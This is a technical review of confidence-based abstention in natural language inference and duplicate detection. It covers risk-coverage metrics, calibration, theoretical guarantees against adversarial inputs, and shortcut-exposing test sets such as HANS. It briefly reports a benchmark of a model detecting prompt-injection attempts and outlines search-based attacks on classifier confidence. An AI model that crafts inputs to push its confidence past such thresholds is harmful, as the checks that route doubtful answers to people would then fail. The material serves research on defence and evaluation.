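# Confidence-Based Abstention Under Adversarial Inputs in Natural Language Inference and Duplicate Detection

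## How a classifier abstains, and how abstention is scored

Selective prediction is classification with the option to abstain. A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed list, and most classifiers also output a number that can serve as a measure of confidence. A selective classifier answers when that number is high and abstains when it is low, so that a person or a larger model can take over. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) traces the definition to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition.

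Abstaining below a confidence threshold helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. On ordinary test data they usually do. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier that errs on about 29% of a standard test set, but on only about 6% of the half where its confidence is highest. On an input built to mislead the model, however, a wrong answer can have as much confidence as a right one, or more, and then it passes the threshold.

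Natural language inference and duplicate detection, two tasks on pairs of sentences, are convenient for studying this. In both, a model can do well on ordinary data by using a shortcut, a surface feature such as word overlap that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it.

### The two tasks and their training sets

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. For example, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport" (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*).

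Duplicate detection, also called paraphrase detection, is the task of deciding whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing. In Hugging Face's copy of data from the question site Quora, "What reasons would there be for Christopher Columbus be considered a villain?" and "Why was Christopher Columbus considered a villain?" are duplicates, but "What is software consulting?" and "What is Software consultant designation?" are not. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Quora can use a classifier for this task to send users to a page where someone has already answered their question.

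Four training sets recur in this literature. The sizes for MNLI and QQP come from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language tasks.

- SNLI has 570,152 NLI pairs. Crowd workers saw a photo caption without the photo and wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that was definitely false.
- MNLI has 393,000 NLI training pairs, with premises from ten sources that include fiction, transcribed speech and government reports.
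- QQP (Quora Question Pairs) has 364,000 training pairs of questions, 63% of them not duplicates.
- MRPC has 5,801 sentence pairs from online news. Human judges found 67% of them equivalent, according to Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*.

People sometimes disagree about the correct label. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label each pair in about a tenth of SNLI, and all five labels agreed on only 58% of those pairs. Some of the predictions scored as errors are therefore on pairs that people label differently.

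### Confidence, threshold, coverage and risk

A neural classifier computes one score per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the K logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

A classifier answers if its MaxProb, the highest probability it assigns to any label, exceeds a threshold t, and abstains otherwise. For example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 for the three NLI labels give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so MaxProb is 0.936. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) uses MaxProb as the baseline for judging more elaborate confidence scores.

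With K labels, MaxProb cannot fall below 1/K, so in duplicate detection, which has two labels, a threshold below 0.5 never causes an abstention. Some services rescale MaxProb to remove this floor. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, returns probabilities over options supplied by the caller and generates no text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reproduces its documented formula for confidence, (K × MaxProb − 1)/(K − 1). On a two-option question, this formula turns a MaxProb of 0.95 into a confidence of 0.90, so a threshold copied from one system to another may not correspond to the same MaxProb.

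Two quantities describe a selective classifier at a given threshold, on a test set of n inputs:

coverage(t) = (inputs with confidence above t) / n

selective risk(t) = (wrong answers with confidence above t) / (inputs with confidence above t)

Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it, AURC, condenses the curve into one number, and lower is better. If r_k is the selective risk when the system answers only its k most confident inputs, then

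AURC = (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n) / n

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret this as the expected risk at a randomly chosen coverage level.

Suppose a model makes ten predictions, three of them wrong:

| Rank | Confidence | Answer | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0 | 0.00 |
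| 3 | 0.95 | wrong | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.92 | right | 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | right | 1 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.81 | right | 1 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.74 | wrong | 2 | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.66 | right | 2 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.58 | right | 2 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.45 | wrong | 3 | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the system answers nine inputs and gets two wrong, a risk of 0.22. At 0.7, it answers seven and still gets two wrong, so the risk rises to 0.29. At 0.9, it answers four and gets one wrong, a risk of 0.25. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore removes five answers, four of them correct, and leaves the rest slightly less reliable, because one wrong answer has a confidence of 0.95 and stays above the threshold. On the risk-coverage curve, risk is zero for the two most confident answers, rises to 0.33 with the third, falls to 0.17 at a coverage of 0.6, and ends at the overall error rate of 0.30. The AURC is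 the mean of the last column, 0.20.

Of that 0.20, the error at confidence 0.95 contributes 0.143, the one at 0.74 0.048, and the one at 0.45 0.010. They differ because an error at rank r raises the risk at every coverage level from r onwards, so it adds (1/r + 1/(r+1) + … + 1/n)/n to the AURC. For large test sets, the sum in parentheses approaches −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of inputs with lower confidence, and it grows without limit towards the top of the ranking. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, a 2025 paper, uses this form of AURC.

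Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, regard AURC's heavy weighting of confident errors as a defect. They found that on one image test set, the confidence score with the lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC because of a few confident errors on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the errors among answered inputs by the number of all inputs, not just the answered ones, so an error's weight falls linearly down the confidence ranking. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 confidence scores on five of six datasets. The heavy weighting has some merit for adversarial inputs, since confident errors are the ones that pass a strict threshold. But once a threshold is fixed, the selective risk at that threshold is more relevant than an average over thresholds that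 will never be used.

### What a good AURC looks like

An AURC is hard to interpret without the error rate at full coverage, e. If confidence carries no information, the system abstains in arbitrary order and the risk stays near e at every coverage level, so the AURC is about e. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this as its random baseline.

A perfect ranking puts every correct answer above every error. The risk is then zero up to a coverage of 1 − e. Beyond that point the system has run out of correct answers, and at coverage c its risk is 1 − (1 − e)/c. Integrating from 1 − e to 1 gives the value that Geifman and colleagues derived:

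AURC of a perfect ranking ≈ e + (1 − e) ln(1 − e)

With e = 0.6, a plausible error rate on a hard test set, the two reference values are 0.60 and 0.23. Confidence can also rank answers worse than chance. If every error has higher confidence than every correct answer, the same kind of integral gives e − e ln e, or 0.91.

An AURC of 0.23 is thus what a perfect ranking achieves for a model that is wrong 60% of the time. It is also what a random ranking achieves for a model that is wrong 23% of the time. To tell such cases apart, Geifman and colleagues subtract the perfect value and call the remainder excess AURC, or E-AURC:

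E-AURC = AURC − AURC of a perfect ranking at the same accuracy

In the ten-prediction example, a perfect ranking would have an AURC of 0.065. Subtracting this from the actual AURC gives an E-AURC of 0.136, compared with 0.235 for a random ranking. The smooth formula gives 0.050 instead of 0.065 because it is an approximation for large n.

E-AURC still depends on accuracy after the subtraction, as Traub and colleagues stress. A random ranking has an E-AURC of about −(1 − e) ln(1 − e), which is 0.05 when the error rate e is 0.05 and 0.37 when e is 0.6, though the ranking is equally uninformative in both cases. Comparing E-AURC between an easy test set and a hard one therefore exaggerates how much the ranking has deteriorated. E-AURC is a fair measure for comparing methods with similar accuracy on the same test set.

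### Calibration and ranking

Is a confidence of 0.9 right nine times in ten? That is a question about calibration, and AURC does not answer it. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

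Deußer and colleagues, for instance, use 15 bins of equal width.

Two hypothetical models are each right on 70 of 100 inputs. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for abstaining because errors and correct answers get the same value. The second gives its correct answers 0.99 and its errors 0.97. Its ECE is high, at 0.28, but abstaining below a threshold of 0.98 removes every error and keeps every correct answer.

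*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) distinguishes selective prediction, which depends on relative confidence (the order of the scores), from calibration, which depends on absolute confidence (their values). Any strictly increasing transformation of the scores therefore leaves selective accuracy at each coverage level unchanged. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same point.

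This limits what recalibration can do for abstention. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides all logits by a constant T before the softmax. With three labels, this can reorder inputs a little. For example, logits of (3, 2, −10) and (2, 0.3, 0.3) give MaxProbs of 0.731 and 0.732, but T = 2 reverses their order, giving 0.622 and 0.539. With two labels, as in duplicate detection, the order cannot change because MaxProb depends only on the gap between the logits. Rabanser and Papernot tested temperature scaling on three image classifiers and found that it consistently improved ECE but left E-AURC roughly unchanged. Averaging several independently trained networks, which does reorder predictions, improved both.

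Current systems show both bad thresholds and bad rankings, which are much harder to fix. Deußer and colleagues gave Jev 116 prompts and asked it to flag attempts at prompt injection (text meant to hijack a model's instructions). At a threshold of 0.5, it raised no false alarms but caught only half of the attacks. Yet its ranking was nearly perfect. The chance that an attack scored above a harmless prompt (the AUROC) was 0.982, so a lower threshold would have caught more attacks. When Jev had to pick out legally void clauses in German contracts, a threshold tuned on training data made no difference, because the AUROC was only 0.784 and the scores of void and valid clauses overlapped. These AUROCs measure how well Jev ranked positive cases above negative ones. Abstention requires ranking right answers above wrong ones, but the diagnosis works the same way.

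Comparing a model's predicted and actual success rates can overstate the quality of its predictions even more than ECE does. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to predict, before attempting a maths problem, whether it could solve it. The model predicted success on 82.4% of problems, and the true share was 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its individual predictions were right, while predicting success every time would have been right for 81.8%.

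Kamath and colleagues add that the ranking survives if a model is equally overconfident on all inputs, but breaks if it is overconfident on only some of them. This matters a good deal for misleading inputs. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at a confidence of 0.90 on ordinary inputs, but only 30% of the time at 0.95 on misleading ones. In a mixture of the two, a stricter threshold discards the ordinary inputs first.

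### In-domain, out-of-domain and adversarial inputs

An in-domain test set comes from the same source as the training data. An out-of-domain set poses the same task with material from another source, such as government reports after training on photo captions. Performance can drop steeply out of domain even though nobody has chosen the inputs to be difficult. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2020), in *Towards Improving Selective Prediction Ability of NLP Systems*, trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, and abstained by MaxProb. The model trained on SNLI had an AURC of 0.028 on SNLI's own test data and 0.142 on MNLI. The model trained on MRPC had an AURC of 0.061 on MRPC and 0.405 on QQP. The QQP figure is worse than the score of about 0.37 that a rule would get by always answering "not a duplicate" and abstaining at random, if the test data had the same balance of labels as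 QQP's training set.

An adversarial input is one that a person or program selected because a shortcut or a particular model gives the wrong answer on it. The distinction between adversarial and out-of-domain data is partly convention. The same three researchers classified the NLI Stress Test as out-of-domain in the 2020 paper and as adversarial in the 2022 one. How the inputs are produced matters more than the label, and there are three main ways to produce them.

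Programs can generate adversarial inputs from templates or by swapping words. "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse" contain the same words but have different meanings, so a model that relies on word overlap will call them duplicates. HANS for NLI and PAWS for duplicate detection use this approach. Because these datasets target a shortcut rather than a particular model, results can be compared across models and years.

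People can also write the inputs by hand. For ANLI, annotators with a model in the loop wrote hypotheses to make it fail. For the GLUE diagnostic set, experts made minimal edits to real sentences. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" is neutral towards "I have never seen a hummingbird". Handwritten inputs are more varied than templates, but when the writers worked against a specific model, the inputs reflect that model's weaknesses, which a later model may not share.

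A search-based attack generates inputs for each model separately instead of using a fixed test set. It automatically edits an input, queries the model, keeps the edits that move the output toward the attacker's goal, and stops when the model errs or its confidence has changed enough. The result depends on how many queries and what kinds of edit the attacker may use. The attack can target the confidence score itself, which matters wherever a service acts automatically on answers above a threshold.

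## Theory: what a confidence threshold can guarantee when inputs are chosen to mislead

### Chow's rule and a certified threshold

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and an abstention has a loss of c, between 0 and 1. If the most probable label for an input has probability p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p, so it is better than abstaining exactly when p exceeds 1 − c. This is known as Chow's rule. With c = 0.1, the system should answer when p is above 0.9 and abstain when it is below. Answering the inputs with the highest p also gives the lowest selective risk at any given coverage, because any other selection of the same size would replace some of those inputs with ones that have a lower p.

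The rule is optimal only if p is the true posterior, meaning the actual frequency of the label among inputs that look the same to the classifier in the population where the system operates. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) describes Chow's 1970 result as one about well-specified models. A neural network provides only an estimate of p, learned from one population.

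Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, do without correct probabilities. Their procedure takes a trained classifier, any confidence score, a target risk, a permitted failure probability δ and m labelled inputs. It runs a binary search over thresholds, which takes k = log₂ m steps, rounded up. At each threshold it counts the errors E among the n inputs answered, and solves for the error rate b at which so few errors would be very unlikely:

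Σ_{j=0}^{E} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ/k

If b is under the target, the search tries a lower threshold to gain coverage; otherwise it tries a higher one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is no higher than b at every threshold tried. With m = 5,000 and δ = 0.001, even a threshold that leaves 1,000 answers and no errors certifies only that the risk is at most 0.94%. The bound still allowed useful coverage when Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For a target of 1%, the threshold kept 79% of a separate half of the data, with an error rate of 0.92%.

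The guarantee holds however bad the confidence score is, though a bad score reduces coverage or leaves the search with a bound well above the target. The proof assumes that the labelled inputs and the later ones are independent draws from the same distribution. In practice they have to be exchangeable, meaning that if someone shuffled the two sets together, nothing about the inputs should reveal which set each came from. Somebody who picks inputs because they mislead the model breaks this assumption, and even a small share of such inputs can raise the risk well above the certified level. For example, suppose a system has a certified risk of 1% on ordinary inputs but is wrong on 70% of the misleading inputs that pass the threshold. If those make up 3% of the inputs it answers, its overall risk is 3.1%.

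### How a shortcut passes the threshold

An invented example shows how a model can satisfy Chow's rule in training and fail completely afterwards. A duplicate detector uses only word overlap. In its training data, 95% of high-overlap pairs are duplicates, so it assigns "duplicate" a probability of 0.95 whenever overlap is high. This probability is perfectly calibrated and is the true posterior given high overlap, so a threshold of 0.9 correctly accepts these pairs, with an error rate of 5%.

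Now someone assembles a test set in which every pair has high overlap but only 30% are duplicates. Many of the pairs are like "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse." The model's output depends only on overlap, so it gives every pair 0.95 again and is right 30% of the time. The threshold of 0.9 rejects nothing, and any threshold above 0.95 rejects everything. The AURC is therefore about 0.70, while a perfect ranking at the same accuracy would reach 0.34.

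Recalibrating the model with labels from the new set would lower the probability of "duplicate" to 0.30. The answer would change to "not a duplicate" at a confidence of 0.70, and the 0.9 threshold would reject every pair. That is much safer, but it still does not separate the pairs the model gets right from those it gets wrong. Separating them requires information about word order, which this model does not use.

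### When a stricter threshold lowers accuracy

Real models use more than one feature, and their confidences on such a test set spread out. Whether a threshold then helps depends on how the errors and the correct answers are distributed, which is what Jones and colleagues analyse. They convert MaxProb to a scale that starts at zero. With two labels, the confidence is ½ ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is MaxProb. The margin of a prediction is this confidence if the answer is right, and minus the confidence if it is wrong. At a threshold τ, the system answers correctly on inputs with a margin of at least τ, answers wrongly where the margin is −τ or lower, and abstains in between. If F(x) is the share of inputs with a margin of at most x, accuracy on the answered inputs is

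A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

Jones and colleagues assume that the margins are distributed symmetrically around their mean, and that the logarithm of F is concave below the mean. A bell curve meets both conditions, and so does an equal mixture of two bell curves of the same width. They prove that, under these assumptions, raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if accuracy at full coverage is at least one half, and never improves accuracy otherwise.

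If margins follow a normal distribution with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1, the model is right on 31% of inputs at full coverage. At τ = 1 (a MaxProb of 0.88), it answers 38% of inputs and is right on 18% of those. At τ = 2 (a MaxProb of 0.98), it answers 7% and is right on 8.5% of those. At τ = 1, the remaining errors lie more than 0.5 standard deviations below the mean, while the remaining correct answers lie more than 1.5 above it. A normal distribution thins out faster further from its mean, so each rise in the threshold removes a larger proportion of the correct answers than of the errors.

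The dividing line is 50% accuracy, regardless of the number of labels. NLI has three labels, so a model that is right 40% of the time does better than guessing but is still below the line.

The assumptions fit real models only partly. On CelebA, where the task was to classify hair colour in photographs, the group with the lowest accuracy started below one half, and its accuracy fell as the threshold rose, as predicted. On two other image datasets, the worst group started above one half, but its accuracy rose and then fell. The margins on those datasets had a long tail of confident errors, a case the proofs do not cover. Starting above one half therefore does not guarantee that a group's accuracy will keep rising with the threshold.

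The NLI experiment gave a milder result. Jones and colleagues trained BERT on MNLI and grouped the pairs by label and by whether they contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". NLI models tend to predict contradiction when these words occur, a well-known shortcut. The worst group was typically neutral pairs with a negation word, for which the shortcut gives the wrong label. As average coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst. Abstention helped every group, but it cut the error rate by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three quarters in the second-worst, so the accuracy gap between them widened from 12 to 20 percentage points.

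Nobody had chosen those pairs to mislead the model, and the group's accuracy started above one half. On a test set made up entirely of pairs on which the shortcut fails, accuracy can be well below one half, and the theory then predicts a decline.

### Averaging predictors that share a shortcut

Averaging several networks is a standard way to get better confidence scores, and it improved the ranking in Rabanser and Papernot's image experiments. It works by cancelling errors that differ from network to network. Suppose each network's score on an input is off by a common amount b plus an independent random error with variance s². Averaging M networks reduces the variance of the random error to s²/M but leaves b unchanged, however large M is.

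A shortcut that all the networks learned from the same training data is such a common error. In the invented example, ten models each output 0.95, so their average is also 0.95 and there is no disagreement between them to serve as a warning sign. Averaging can even lower accuracy. If the spread in the bell-curve example came entirely from each model's own random errors, averaging the logits of four models would halve the standard deviation and leave the mean at −0.5. Accuracy at full coverage would then fall from 31% to 16%, because the random errors that made some answers correct would be smaller.

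Jones and colleagues provide indirect evidence by repeating their experiments with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network ten times with random units switched off and treats low variance among the outputs as high confidence. The worst group on MNLI again improved slowly, and overall results were slightly worse than with MaxProb. But ten runs of one network are more alike than ten separately trained networks, which might rely on different shortcuts. Averaging those networks should help to the extent that their shortcuts differ.

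### Detecting adversarial inputs instead

For one broad class of attacks, recognising a manipulated input is not much easier than labelling it correctly, as Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. This weakens the case for leaving the confidence score alone and training the system to recognise adversarial inputs, an approach that assumes recognition is the easier task.

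An attacker may alter an input x by at most a distance ε. A detector is robust on x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the correct label or abstains. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never abstains and is robust at distance ε/2, with an error rate no higher than the detector's. Given an input altered by at most ε/2, the classifier runs the detector and uses its answer if it gives one. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered input for any input the detector will label, and returns that label. When the detector is robust on x, the search always succeeds because x is in range, and the label is correct because any input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x. A similar construction turns a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε.

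Tramèr used this to check 14 published defences for image classifiers. One detector's reported results implied a classifier with 75% accuracy under attacks of a given size, when the best known classifier reached 30%. For 12 of the 14 defences, the reported results implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, though none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most of the papers tested their detector only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade it, and stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

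The theorem does not show that detectors are useless in practice, or that any particular one fails. The constructed classifier relies on a search that is intractable for a neural network, so an efficient detector could exist without a corresponding efficient classifier. Tramèr considers this unlikely to explain the reported results, because the evidence suggests that a shortage of data, not computing power, limits robust classifiers. The definition also counts every abstention on an unaltered input as an error, so the theorem hardly restricts a service willing to send 40% of its ordinary traffic to human reviewers.

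The proof can cover text because it works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and a count of changed words can do so. But it also assumes that the original label stays correct for every input within the allowed distance, which fails when swapping two words changes the meaning. The result therefore applies more naturally to attacks that replace words with synonyms than to test sets such as PAWS.

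### Guarantees for a batch of inputs

Guarantees against arbitrary misleading inputs exist, but they require more than a trained model and a threshold. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) explain in *Beyond Perturbations* that if the set of inputs a system will answer is fixed in advance, an attacker who finds a single error in that set can submit it repeatedly and drive the error rate to 100%. Their remedy is to let the system inspect the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which ones to answer. This is realistic for an overnight job but less so for a live service.

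Their algorithm, Rejectron, also needs n labelled training inputs and a known class of functions that contains the true labelling rule. It starts with a classifier h that fits the training data. It then looks for another function in the class that agrees with h on every training input but disagrees on many test inputs, and rejects the test inputs on which the two disagree. It repeats this until no such function is left. The true labelling rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training data, so the search cannot end while h still makes many errors on the accepted test inputs. Because Rejectron never rejects a training input, it rarely rejects a new input from the same source.

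With n test inputs as well, and probability at least 1 − δ, two quantities are both at most

√((2d/n) log₂ 2n) + (1/n) log₂(1/δ)

The guarantee covers the errors as a share of the test set and the share of ordinary inputs that the system would reject. Here d is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the model, the training data and the algorithm, and replaces the entire test set.

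With d = 10 and 10,000 inputs of each kind, the bound is 17%, and lowering it to 2% takes about a million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the dependence on √(d/n) is unavoidable, whereas without an attacker the error falls roughly as d/n. Modern language models have far more than ten degrees of freedom, so the bound is vacuous for them at any realistic sample size.

The assumption about the function class is even more troublesome. If the best function in the class is wrong on a share η of the training and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee a total of errors and needless rejections below the order of √η. For an η of 4%, that is about 20%, up to a constant factor. In NLI, η is unlikely to be tiny because people disagree about many labels. A class that contains only rules about word overlap has no good function for the misleading pairs.

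### Guarantees for a stream of inputs

A live service sees inputs one at a time. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, model this as T rounds. In each round the system receives either a clean input, drawn from a fixed distribution, or one injected by an attacker. It answers or abstains without being told which kind it received, and then learns the correct label. The system is penalized for any wrong answer and for abstaining on a clean input, but not for abstaining on an injected one. Chow's rule, by contrast, penalizes every abstention.

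Three results cover increasingly difficult versions of this problem. Goel and colleagues assume that the system knows the distribution of clean inputs. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) removes that assumption. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, November 2026) also removes the assumption that labels follow some rule in the function class.

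| Clean distribution | Labels | Attacker | Wrong answers | Abstentions on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Follow a rule in the class | Adapts to the system | d² ln T | 6d |
| Unknown | Follow a rule in the class | Fixes injected inputs in advance | T^(3α) | d² (log T)^(5/3) T^(1−α) |
| Unknown | Arbitrary | Adapts to the system | Those of the best function in the class, plus √(T^(1+α) log N) | T^(1−α) + D log² T |

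The last two rows leave out constant factors. The parameter α sets the tradeoff between wrong answers and abstentions, and can be up to 1/3 in the second row and up to 1 in the third. N and D measure the complexity of the function class in Montasser's analysis.

None of these bounds grows with the number of injected inputs. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the bounds in the first row are about 1,400 wrong answers and 60 needless abstentions, even if the attacker controls half of the traffic. A system that abstains whenever two functions that fit all the labels so far disagree about the new input never makes a mistake, but for many simple classes it can end up abstaining on most clean inputs. Goel and colleagues risk some errors in order to abstain less. They measure the remaining uncertainty as the chance that a handful of fresh clean inputs could still receive every possible combination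 of labels. Their system abstains only if at least 60% of this uncertainty would remain whichever label is correct. Otherwise it answers with the label that would leave more uncertainty, so each wrong answer removes at least 40% of it, which limits the number of errors an attacker can force.

The guarantees are weaker when the system does not know the clean distribution. Yu and Blanchard show that for some classes with d = 1, any system must give at least T^α/32 wrong answers or make at least T^(1−α)/2 needless abstentions over T rounds. With α = ½ and a million rounds, that is at least 31 wrong answers or 500 needless abstentions. When the distribution is known, the corresponding upper limits are 14 wrong answers and 6 needless abstentions. Their algorithm handles every class of finite VC dimension, but only if the attacker fixes the injected inputs in advance. If the attacker reacts to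 the system's behaviour, they need the class to have additional structure, as linear classifiers do. Whether all classes of finite VC dimension are learnable against such an attacker is an open question.

Montasser gets around this with brackets. A bracket is a pair of functions, and it encloses any function that gives the same label as the pair wherever the two agree. The system answers where the two functions of a bracket agree, abstains where they differ, and gives less weight to brackets that have produced wrong answers. N is the number of brackets needed to enclose the whole class tightly, and D is the VC dimension of the functions that form them. The method covers linear classifiers and neural networks with threshold units. With α = 1/3, both error terms grow as T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds before multiplying by the other factors.

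Montasser's guarantee is relative to the best function in the class, so it can allow many errors when every function in the class relies on a shortcut. Suppose the class contains only rules based on overlap, and the stream consists of the high-overlap pairs from the invented example. The best rule is to answer "not a duplicate" every time, which is wrong on 30% of pairs. A system could make that many mistakes and still satisfy the bound.

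### Learning the threshold itself

The approach closest to what a deployed service could do adjusts only the threshold and leaves the model and its confidence score unchanged. In *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, Lee, Jung and Park (2025) choose a threshold in each round and update it using a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answer. They assume nothing about a function class or a data distribution, and an attacker may choose each input based on everything that happened in earlier rounds. One reaction gives information about many thresholds, because if the system answered at a confidence of 0.8, every threshold below 0.8 would have produced the same answer and the same reaction.

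For a target risk α, Lee and colleagues bound how far the number of wrong answers can exceed α times the number of answers. This excess grows no faster than √T, up to a factor that depends on how many thresholds are available. Dividing it by the number of answers gives the excess in selective risk, so the guarantee is weak for a system that answers rarely. Because the guarantee is an average over time, an attacker can still cause a burst of confident errors before the threshold adjusts. The guarantee also requires accurate feedback.

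A moving threshold also doesn't guarantee any minimum coverage. It can't change how the model ranks inputs by confidence, so if confident answers keep turning out wrong, it can only make the model abstain more. On the invented high-overlap pairs, with a target risk of 5%, the threshold would rise above 0.95 and the model would then answer nothing.

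## Fixed test sets that defeat shortcuts: the 17-dataset comparison of abstention methods

The invented duplicate detector in the previous section gives every high-overlap pair a confidence of 0.95, so no threshold can separate its right answers on those pairs from its wrong ones. Real models might do better. The broadest test up to 2022 comes from Varshney and colleagues, who trained BERT on six datasets, computed its confidence in several ways and measured AURC on 17 datasets. Other researchers had built six of the 17 to expose weaknesses such as shortcuts. To interpret the results, readers need to know which wrong answers models tend to give on these six sets and how often a shortcut is right on them.

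### HANS: three shortcuts that rely on overlap

An NLI model can label many MNLI examples correctly by answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to find out whether models use this shortcut or two narrower versions of it.

| Shortcut | Assumes that a premise entails | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
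|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any sentence made from its words | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | any unbroken run of its words | The judges heard the actors resigned. | The judges heard the actors. |
| Constituent | any complete clause or phrase in it | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

These shortcuts work well on MNLI's training data. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it, so "entailment" is right for 89% of such pairs. For the two narrower shortcuts, it is right for about 95%. A model that relies on them and reports a probability of about 0.9 is therefore well calibrated on MNLI. The model may learn little about word order even from the exceptions. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis does not, so a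 model can handle them by predicting "contradiction" whenever it sees that pattern.

For each of the three shortcuts, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates that support it and five that contradict it, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. HANS has 30,000 pairs in total, and the shortcuts give the right answer on half of them. Its only labels are "entailment" and "non-entailment", because neutral and contradiction were often hard to tell apart in these sentences. If a model predicts neutral or contradiction, the prediction counts as non-entailment.

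BERT-base got 84% of MNLI right. On HANS, it got 95% to 99% of the entailed pairs right, but only 4% of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and 16% of the non-entailed pairs for each of the other two shortcuts. Its accuracy was 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer. Crowd workers got 76% of a sample of HANS pairs right, with similar accuracy on both labels, and three linguists got 97% right.

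BERT's overall accuracy on HANS was about 55%, only slightly above the 50% that a model gets by always following the shortcuts. Such a model's selective risk stays near 50% at every threshold.

### Breaking NLI and the stress tests

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018) built the test set in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* by taking premises from SNLI's training set and replacing a single word or short phrase with a synonym, a more general term, an antonym or an incompatible alternative. For example, "The man is holding an electric guitar" contradicts "The man is holding a saxophone" under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event. Every replacement word also occurs in SNLI's training data, and three crowd workers checked each pair.

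Glockner and colleagues estimate that humans score 94% on the resulting test set, Breaking NLI, compared with 88% on SNLI. But three neural models that scored 85% to 88% on SNLI's own test data scored only 52% to 66% on the new pairs. One of the models was right 40% of the time when the two words had never occurred on opposite sides of a contradiction in training, and 98.5% of the time when they had done so at least 100 times.

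Of the set's 8,193 pairs, 7,164 are contradictions, 982 are entailments and 47 are neutral. Always answering "contradiction" would be right on 87% of pairs, more than any system Glockner and colleagues tested, including two that used WordNet, a database of word relations. Because of this imbalance, they advise against using the set as a main evaluation. A model that tends to predict contradiction would look both accurate and well suited to abstention here.

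*Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) based its tests on the errors of a strong MNLI model, sorted by likely cause. Of 100 sampled errors, the researchers attributed 29 to word overlap and 13 to negation words. They then wrote programs to generate large numbers of pairs with such difficulties and tested six models on them. The models' accuracy on ordinary MNLI data was between 64% and 74%.

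| Test | Construction | Accuracy of the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | Replace a word with its opposite: "I love the Cinderella story", "I hate the Cinderella story" | 6–36% |
| Numerical reasoning | Change or qualify a number: 350 pounds of cement is less than 750 pounds | 21–31% |
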